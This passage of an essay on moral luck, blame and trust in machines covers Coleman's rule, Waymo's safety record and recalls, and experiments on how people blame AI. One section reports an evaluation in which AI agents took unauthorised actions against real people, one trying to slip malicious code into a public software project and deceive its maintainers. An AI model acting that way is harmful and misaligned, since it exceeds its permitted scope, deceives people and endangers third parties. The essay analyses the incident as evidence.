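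Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, defends the opposite view, that the driver who kills deserves more blame. He argues against the idea that people deserve blame for what they would have done. He doesn't rely on the feeling that the driver who kills is worse, because common sense also includes the feeling that the two drivers are equal. In his example, Charles enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would gamble away the family's savings at a casino, but he keeps his job and has no idea that he would do this. His wife, Jan, learns of it from an angel and blames him. Hartman points out that her blame would bewilder Charles, who finds gambling away one's savings repugnant and has no plans to do it. He has nothing to make amends for. This is evidence that Charles isn't blameworthy, and so that the situations a person actually faces affect how much blame they deserve.

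The example supports circumstantial moral luck, but it doesn't settle the case of Arnold and Brian, because the most popular position in the debate accepts luck in circumstances and denies luck in results. Hartman thinks nobody can defend this position by appealing to fairness. If it is unfair for Brian to deserve more blame because a pedestrian was there, it is just as unfair for a corrupt judge to deserve more blame than her equally corrupt colleague because somebody offered her a bribe. Anyone who applies this standard of fairness to every kind of luck will have to conclude that nobody deserves blame for anything.

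*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* replies that the judge was unlucky to receive the offer, but people blame her for taking it, which was up to her. In Brian's case, people blame him more because of the death, which luck decided. The difference is real and makes the popular position more stable than Hartman allows, though it doesn't prove that the position is true.

### Blame looks back and trust looks forward

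Arnold and Brian both drove drunk, but only Brian killed someone. Enoch and Marmor think they deserve equal blame, while Hartman thinks Brian deserves more because of the consequences he is responsible for, not because of his state of mind. Someone deciding whether to accept a lift from Arnold or Brian next month doesn't have to settle who is more to blame, because unless the death has changed Brian, the two men are equally likely to drive drunk again.

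Gerald Lang disagrees with Hartman about this. In his example, Akira and Dylan each press a button under a sign warning that people will die or suffer severe harm. Akira's button breaks one person's arm, and Dylan's kills ten people. Lang thinks the worse result makes Dylan's inner state morally worse. Even if he is right, Dylan's inner state is worse only because of what his button happened to do, and that gives no reason to expect him to behave differently from Akira the next time they face such a button.

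Something like Zimmerman's view is correct for trust, though it is hard to believe as an account of blame. Jan has no right to scold Charles, but she would be wise to have the bank require both signatures on the savings account. She needed an angel to find out what her husband would do in a situation that hadn't come up, whereas an engineer can often find this out about a machine by setting up the situation and watching.

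After a death, Brian, or a firm in his position, also has someone to answer to. How they answer is new evidence about them, which lucky people and firms never have to provide.

### Coleman's rule

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a rule for deciding when to place trust in someone. It is really a rule for reliance, since it ignores what anyone owes. Let *p* be the probability that things go well, *G* the gain if they do and *L* the loss if they don't. The expected gain is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*, so relying is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranged, the rule is to rely when

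*p* / (1 − *p*) > *L* / *G*

Suppose Vera runs a pharmacy and is considering leasing a robot for a year to fill prescriptions. A sound robot would save her £10,000, while an unsound one would cost her £90,000 in claims and lost customers. The loss is 9 times the gain, so she should lease it only if the odds that it is sound are better than 9 to 1, that is, if *p* exceeds 0.9.

### What one mistake reveals

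A sound robot puts the wrong tablets in the bag in 1 per cent of prescriptions, and an unsound one in 10 per cent. (Real machines would have to be far better, but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.) An error harms the patient 1 time in 20. The rest of the time, somebody notices or the tablets do no damage. Vera also knows that 10 per cent of these robots are unsound, which puts her exactly at Coleman's threshold.

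If 1,000 such robots each fill one prescription, the 100 unsound robots will make about 10 mistakes in total, and the 900 sound ones will make about 9. If Vera sees her robot make a mistake, the chance that it is unsound is therefore 10 in 19, or about 53 per cent.

A mistake gives Vera the same reason to doubt the robot whether or not it harms the patient. Among both unsound and sound robots, 1 mistake in 20 leads to harm, so the harmful mistakes also divide between them 10 to 9. For example, Vera has as much reason to doubt the robot if a patient notices at home that her tablets are the wrong colour and brings them back as if the patient ends up in hospital.

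| What Vera learns about one prescription | Chance that the robot is unsound |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Wrong tablets, patient harmed | 53% |
| Wrong tablets, patient unharmed | 53% |
| Right tablets | 9.2% |
| Patient unharmed, but nobody checked the tablets | 9.96% |

The bottom row shows why records of harm can mislead. If 100 patients take their tablets and none is harmed, the chance that the robot is unsound falls only to about 6.6 per cent, because even an unsound robot would fill 100 prescriptions without hurting anyone about 61 per cent of the time. If Vera checks the same 100 bags and finds no mistakes, the chance falls below 1 in 100,000.

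So near misses should count as much as accidents in estimates of how sound a system is, provided that a mistake is equally dangerous whichever kind of robot makes it. If an unsound robot's mistakes did harm 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 20, a harmful mistake would raise the chance of unsoundness to 69 per cent and a harmless one to 51 per cent. An accident would then be stronger evidence of unsoundness than a near miss, though not by much. Richards's explanation therefore still partly applies when the conduct is known, because the result may indicate how bad the mistake was.

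Vera may also learn from an accident how harmful a mistake is, which is a separate matter from whether the robot is sound. If she thought wrong tablets were mostly harmless and three patients in a row go to hospital after taking them, she was wrong about how harmful they are.

One mistake does not always mean that she should stop, either. A 53 per cent chance of unsoundness is enough reason to stop if she is deciding on the yearly lease. But if she is deciding only on the next prescription, the chance that it will hurt someone has risen only from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Under Coleman's rule, if an injury is 500 times as bad as a filled prescription is good, the risk was acceptable before the mistake but is now too high. If an injury is only 9 times as bad, the risk is still worth taking.

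### Luck at scale

A pharmacist who makes a single mistake will probably get away with it. A chain of pharmacies whose robots make 100 mistakes almost certainly won't. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them does harm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The chain should expect about five injured patients. Luck still determines which patients are injured, but it has little effect on whether any are.

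In the moral luck debate, as Enoch and Marmor stress, luck means a lack of control rather than a low probability. The chain can't control who takes the wrong tablets, but it controls how many robots it runs and how well it checks them, so it has a great deal of control over whether anyone gets hurt. If it knows the error rate, it can't call the injuries bad luck the way the lone pharmacist might.

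The calculation changes if the mistakes aren't independent, and with identical software they often won't be. Suppose all 100 patients get the same wrong tablet from one batch, and the tablet is harmful only if the batch is contaminated, which has a 1 in 20 chance. Either all 100 patients are harmed or none are. The average number harmed is still five, but the chance that anyone is harmed falls from 99.4 per cent to 5 per cent. If the patients were in ten groups of ten, each with its own batch, that chance would be about 40 per cent.

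In the single-batch case, a chain with 100 mistakes behind it has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and a small chance of a disaster. The more a system's failures share a common cause, the weaker a clean record is as evidence of reliability. Likewise, a hundred wrong bags that all result from confusing the same two tablets are strong evidence of that flaw, but they aren't a hundred separate reasons to think the robot is bad at everything else.

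### The driverless-car record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82 per cent fewer. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes in which someone died or was seriously hurt, with about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

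These differences are too large for chance to plausibly explain. The figures come from the company, but they are based on crash reports that it must send to the federal regulator, and others can download the data and repeat the analysis. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) mentions two independent analyses that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

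The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same areas, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its taxis drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. The figures therefore show that the taxis are safer than the traffic around them, but not how they compare with a sober professional in a new car. An insurance study cited by Waymo comes closer to that comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

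The record has other gaps. It covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few miles on freeways. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stay on roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures also pool many versions of the software.

Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable one. If human drivers hypothetically had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 7 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without a fatal crash.

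A self-driving car's safety record is mainly a record of crashes, so it can leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause one. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its stopped school buses. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. No car hit a child, so these incidents don't appear in the crash rates, and 1,900 such incidents wouldn't have appeared either. The regulator inferred from the cars' mileage that similar unreported incidents had probably happened earlier.

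Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so we can't tell whether 19 violations is many or few without knowing how often people do it on the same routes. The violations also don't invalidate the safety record over 271 million miles, because a car can be much safer than a person overall and still be worse at one particular thing. But parents in Austin who wanted to know how the cars behaved around school buses would have learned more from the buses' cameras than from injury statistics.

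Counting near misses can make the most honest firm look the worst. If Vera reports every wrong bag and a rival pharmacy reports only the errors that send a patient to hospital, the rival will seem safer. Comparing firms by their near misses is fair only if every firm has to report them or someone independent is watching.

### A near miss in a government laboratory

A more alarming near miss occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code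 into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One of them rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The maintainer's refusal was lucky for everyone else, but the agent deserves no credit for it. The agent would have acted the same way if the maintainer had been tired that evening and approved the code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Anyone who would have lost confidence in the agent after a successful attack should lose just as much after this failed one.

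The conditions of the test, not its harmless result, give good reasons to be cautious about what the incident reveals. The public can't use these models in that configuration. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional. If an agent sincerely thought the people it was deceiving were part of an exercise, its conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

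The incident is strong evidence that agents can misbehave in this way, but the figure of 10 runs in 122 is a poor basis for estimating how often they do so in other situations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted. On AISI's figures, it misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and other material online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

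AISI also had good resultant luck. It had given the agents open internet access without monitoring designed to stop them as they worked, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider that risk as the models improved. It would deserve the same criticism if the code had gone through. To its credit, it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, informed the people affected, published an account and is arranging an outside review. But Scientific American reports that the government didn't make the institute's staff available for comment.

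### Can a long record replace responsibility?

For some purposes, a good record of conduct is enough to justify relying on a system. If Vera has checked 1,000 bags and found no mistakes, she has an excellent reason to rely on the robot for the next one, even if it could never understand that the job was its own. Coleman's rule requires a value for *p*, and a good record can provide one.

But the record is evidence about a particular system doing a particular job. Suppose the supplier updates the robot's software, and one update in ten introduces a serious flaw. The chance that Vera's robot is unsound is then back to about 10 per cent, however many bags she checked before the update. To lower it, she needs new tests or a reason to trust the people who wrote the update.

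Waymo says that its crash statistics aren't meant to establish that a new release is safe enough, and that it decides this through a separate internal process before each release. So a passenger who relies on the company's record over 271 million miles is also relying on the people who approved the latest software.

Changes in the weather can matter as much as changes in the software. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that entered a flooded road on 20 April. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars had the same defect. Waymo restricted the cars' operation that day and believed it could fix the software without interrupting the service. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that in May the company suspended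 service in six cities after two more cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. The April incident was a harmless and very informative warning, because millions of dry miles had provided almost no information about floods, just as Maple's clean record provided none about mirrors.

Freeways were another change of conditions. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in 11 incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California's regulator still barred the cars from the state's freeways, and it was right not to wait for somebody to get hurt. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) adds that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a remedy.

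Waymo's withdrawal resembles an example from Nathan Hanna, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he stays away. Hanna uses the case to argue against the idea that people are as blameworthy for what they would do as for what they do. The case also shows how someone with a weakness can be reliable if he recognises it and avoids the situations that bring it out. Similarly, a taxi fleet that can't handle closed lanes may be reliable on city streets, but its reliability depends on someone keeping it there.

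A record can't replace the people who have to notice that conditions have changed, decide that the old figures no longer apply, and take the cars off the road. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, treats inquiry as an inseparable part of moral responsibility and denies that lucky or unlucky outcomes affect what people deserve. On that view, a firm that ignores a near miss has already failed in its responsibility, even if no accident follows.

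A firm's record should also include its repairs. Waymo said it had finished correcting the school-bus problem in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after that, and that the regulator is now investigating whether the correction worked. Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The later violations and Waymo's reply are both relevant to whether people should believe the company the next time it says it has fixed something.

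Responsibility can also enter Coleman's rule directly. If the supplier of Vera's robot agrees to pay £50,000 of the £90,000 she would lose, her loss is only 4 times her gain, and she needs to be only 80 per cent sure that the robot is sound. The promise may also make the supplier more careful, which raises *p*. But it lowers the threshold only for Vera, because the payment wouldn't reduce the harm to patients who took the wrong tablets. If she counts only her own losses, the rule could therefore favour a risk that her patients would have good reason to refuse.

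## How people judge machines after good and bad outcomes

When Vera's robot puts the wrong tablets in a bag, the mistake is equally good evidence against the robot whether or not it hurts a patient. People who hear about such mistakes may not see it that way. Psychologists have tested how much an outcome changes people's judgements, mostly by asking about blame, and the size of the effect depends a lot on how they ask.

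### Two careless mothers

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), asked Americans online about a mother who is about to bath her two-year-old son. The phone rings in the next room, and she leaves him standing beside the full bath for five minutes. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him where she left him. One group of 196 people each read one version, while another 95 read both and rated the two mothers one after the other. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

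The table gives the effect of the outcome as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Judgement | Effect when people read one version | Effect when people read both | Share who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was to leave him | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
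| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserves | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

(The two effects on permissibility are small enough to be due to chance.) People who read only one version judged the unlucky mother more harshly. Most of those who read both blamed the two mothers equally, as the control principle requires, though over a third still wanted different punishments. When Kneer and Machery asked another 89 people directly, 87 per cent agreed that the mothers were equally blameworthy, but only 52 per cent agreed that they deserved equal punishment.

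Another experiment, with 566 people, suggests why the outcome affects the judgment of people who read only one version. Participants who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for those who read the happy version. They were also more inclined to say that the mother should have seen the danger, but they didn't think she had known more about it. This looks like hindsight, because although a drowning is some evidence that it is dangerous to leave a toddler beside a bath, negligence depends on what the mother could have known when the phone rang.

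Kneer and Machery are too quick to conclude that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck doesn't arise. They argue that most people don't have the conflicting reactions that are supposed to create it, but people who have just rated one mother may give the other the same number to be consistent, and a large minority still thought that luck should affect punishment. Hartman's defence of moral luck also doesn't rest on the feeling that the unlucky driver is worse.

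The single version is the more realistic test of how people judge machines, because someone who reads in the newspaper that a Larch van killed Nina doesn't also read about an identical Maple van that happened not to meet anyone with a mirror.

### The robot and the fertiliser

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), an agent called Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves the groundwater badly polluted and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. Jarvis has no control over the weather, so the difference in outcome is resultant luck.

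Each of 513 Americans read one of twelve versions, so each version had only about 43 readers. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, again from 1 to 7.

Participants judged the action about equally wrong regardless of who Jarvis was. Knowledge had the largest effect on blame, accounting for about 22 per cent of the variation in the ratings once the other factors in the design were set aside. The company received nearly as much blame as the employee, which suggests that ordinary people hold institutions responsible.

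When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. Surprisingly, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain came. Stuart and Kneer call this second result the inverse outcome effect, because a bad outcome usually increases the blame a person receives.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this finding than for others. For each comparison, Stuart and Kneer report a *p*-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The outcome clearly affected blame differently for different kinds of agent (*p* < 0.001), although this accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. The robot also clearly got less blame than the employee or company when there was harm. But the comparison between the unlucky robot and the lucky one gave *p* = 0.047 if the robot knew about the pollution and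 *p* = 0.078 if it didn't. With two such comparisons, researchers would normally want at least one value below 0.025. So the strict inverse effect, in which the unlucky robot gets less blame than the lucky one, needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it.

### Why would harm reduce blame?

Stuart and Kneer tentatively suggest that people are trying to avoid a responsibility gap. If nobody falls ill, blaming a robot does no harm. Once there are victims, somebody has to answer to them, and blaming the robot might let the responsible human off. On this account, participants play down the robot's guilt so that a person can still be held responsible. They even seemed less sure that the unlucky robot knew about the pollution than that the unlucky employee did, though participants were told that both knew.

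In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer offered two other explanations. People may use blame to teach better behavior, and after real harm they may prefer to teach the human behind the machine. Or they may want to make an example of someone, and unplugging a guilty robot in public wouldn't deter other robots.

All three explanations imply that blame moves to a human when there is harm. The experiment couldn't show this because participants rated only Jarvis, not the farming company that put the robot in charge of its fields.

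If the effect is real, it could distort what systems learn from people's reactions. Stuart and Kneer point out that a robot trained on blame might come to prefer situations in which it does more harm, because people would blame it less for them.

### Does the effect appear elsewhere?

In the fertiliser experiment, what the robot knew mattered about as much as what the employee knew, and a bad result didn't increase blame for the robot. This is evidence against the idea that people judge one another by their intentions and machines by their results. But in an experiment on car accidents that Stuart and Kneer describe, Hong found that people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and that the difference grew with the harm. Hong's explanation is that people can imagine being the human driver and forgive him a little.

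More harm went with relatively less blame for a robot farmer and relatively more for a robot driver. The results for driving also conflict. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), one group of researchers found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in three studies with 628 participants in total. In the first two, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether it was a human or a machine.

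One reason for the disagreement may be that "machine" covers many different systems. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants saw the human as the main cause of the harm when the human chose both the goal and the means, but they saw the AI as the main cause when it chose the means, even if the human had set the goal. Stuart and Kneer, whose study predates today's chatbots, suspect that some of their participants pictured Jarvis, a robot that could make its own decisions, as a futuristic, human-like machine.

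If people hold an AI system more responsible the more independent it seems, a company has a reason to advertise its product as autonomous, at least to the public, to deflect blame. California's AB 316 already bars companies from using that autonomy as a defence in court.

### Hiding behind a machine

Lufthansa's fares rose sharply in 2017 after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether using an algorithm can shield decision-makers from blame.

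The 149 participants, at a German university in 2019, each tried to solve ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether to use their own answers to determine another participant's bonus or to delegate the task. Half could delegate to another person and half to an algorithm, which the experimenters had programmed to do exactly as well as the people in the room. A computer picked one of the ten puzzles at random, and the other participant got the bonus if the answer to it was right.

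Before learning what had happened, that other participant set a reward or penalty of up to 40 units (4 euros) for each possible case. These are the average rewards:

| Available delegate | Result | Reward for using one's own answers | Reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Right answer | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| Another person | Wrong answer | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| An algorithm | Right answer | 23.8 | 27.0 |
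| An algorithm | Wrong answer | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Only the difference in the bottom row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). People who failed after delegating to an algorithm lost less than people who failed on their own, while delegating to a person made no reliable difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines more easily than to other people.

The result is suggestive at best. The advantage is 4.4 units, or 44 cents, about a sixth of the spread in the rewards. Delegating to the algorithm also earned 3.2 units more when the answer was right, so participants may simply have approved of using it. Finding a significant difference for machines but not for people also doesn't establish that the two differences are unequal. That would require a direct comparison, which Feier and colleagues don't report.

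In the same table, a right answer earned 13 to 15 units more than a wrong one, a much larger effect that has nothing to do with machines. Someone who solved eight of the ten puzzles had a one in five chance of failing, depending on which puzzle the computer picked. Participants set all four rewards side by side, and in that format most of Kneer and Machery's participants no longer blamed the unlucky mother more than the lucky one. But setting a reward is closer to punishing than to blaming, and luck affected punishment even in that format. The participants setting rewards had also gained or lost by the result, so some may have been sharing a bonus.

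### What mock jurors do with a machine's share

The newest experiment examined how people reassign blame when they can't blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about generative AI, such as one in which a system deletes a business's files. Each person judged two of four stories and divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that supplied the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the law doesn't treat an AI system as a person, so it can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

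About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. Blaming the AI was only weakly correlated with how far they thought the AI systems they use every day can plan (0.12) or feel (0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance. This counts slightly against the hypothesis in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) that people blame AI systems because they think such systems can have guilty states of mind. But jurors may have thought differently about the system in the story than about the ones they use.

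Three jurors who judged a case about a leaked manuscript each began by assigning 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When the AI was removed from consideration, one juror gave its whole share to the company. Another increased everyone else's share in proportion, to 12 per cent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share fell even though its AI no longer took any of the fault.

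How common such shifts are depends on who should take on the AI's share of the blame. If the company should take all of it, 73 per cent of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI count as shifts, because jurors moved some of that share elsewhere. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, 27 per cent do. The stricter standard fits the idea that the system is a surrogate for the company. One juror wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". That standard would be unfair in the two stories where the company did nothing to cause the harm, but about three quarters of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from the other two stories.

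Stuart and Kneer hoped that people's reluctance to blame a harmful machine would make it harder for the humans behind it to escape. The mock jurors give less reason for hope, because taking blame away from a machine doesn't ensure that it reaches the company. In 40 of the 97 verdicts, some of it went to the victim. That can be very expensive, since some American courts apply a rule called contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. (Telling jurors about rules of this kind rarely changed their verdicts.)

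Every story ended in harm, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would have treated a lucky system differently.

### Blame, trust and use

None of these experiments measured trust, and it shouldn't be inferred from the blame ratings. Suppose Vera's robot gives a patient the wrong tablets. The patient may blame only Vera and still refuse to take anything the robot has packed. Another patient may be furious with the robot but keep using the pharmacy because it is the only one in the village.

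Feier and colleagues measured people's willingness to use a machine, which didn't clearly match how they assigned blame. Participants who could delegate to the algorithm did so 56 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who could delegate to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of mistakes people thought they had made themselves did predict delegation. In an earlier experiment, Gogoll and Uhl had found a strong aversion to letting algorithms decide what other people would be paid. Feier and colleagues doubt that a lack of trust explains such aversion, because in other research people relied on robots too much, even with lives at stake.

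The blame experiments also don't show whether people trust a system more when they know who will answer for it. Larch could test this by telling half its customers that Stella will answer for any accident. It would need to ask them separately whether they expect the vans to be safe and whether they think the firm owes them safety, because Stella's promise might change only the second belief. As with apologies, a rise in trust would show only that the promise had persuaded customers, not that Stella could keep it.

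A similar experiment could test whether people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after one mistake. For a fair comparison, it would have to give both equally good records beforehand, as Feier and colleagues did with their algorithm. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) has the subtitle "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". If people do react that way, they are sometimes right to, because copies of a system share its flaws. But a flaw in one tyre camera is much weaker evidence about a camera from another company with different software.

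### Can people's reactions justify distrust?

People seem to disagree about whether to blame machines. In several experiments that Stuart and Kneer review, 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming a machine for breaking a moral norm. The mock jurors were more reluctant, perhaps because they were assigning legal fault and had three other parties to choose from. Experiments like these can correct philosophers who appeal to what everybody thinks, as Robert Sparrow did when he wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible.

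Most people could be comfortable blaming a robot even if it isn't a proper object of blame. Stuart and Kneer accept this in the earlier version of their paper, and add that such a mistake could still matter to the law if enough people made it. Similarly, if 90 per cent of patients distrusted Grace's triage software, the hospital would have a serious practical problem, but we couldn't tell from that figure whether the software misses heart attacks or whether it can owe Grace anything.

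Experiments can show that people distrust machines for the wrong reasons. Suppose people in a survey read about two identical robots that made the same mistake, and they distrusted only the one whose mistake hurt somebody. They would be wrong about at least one of the robots, unless the injury revealed something new about how dangerous the mistake was. The survey alone couldn't show which one, because distrusting both robots or neither could be reasonable, depending on how often the robots make mistakes and whether anyone corrects them.
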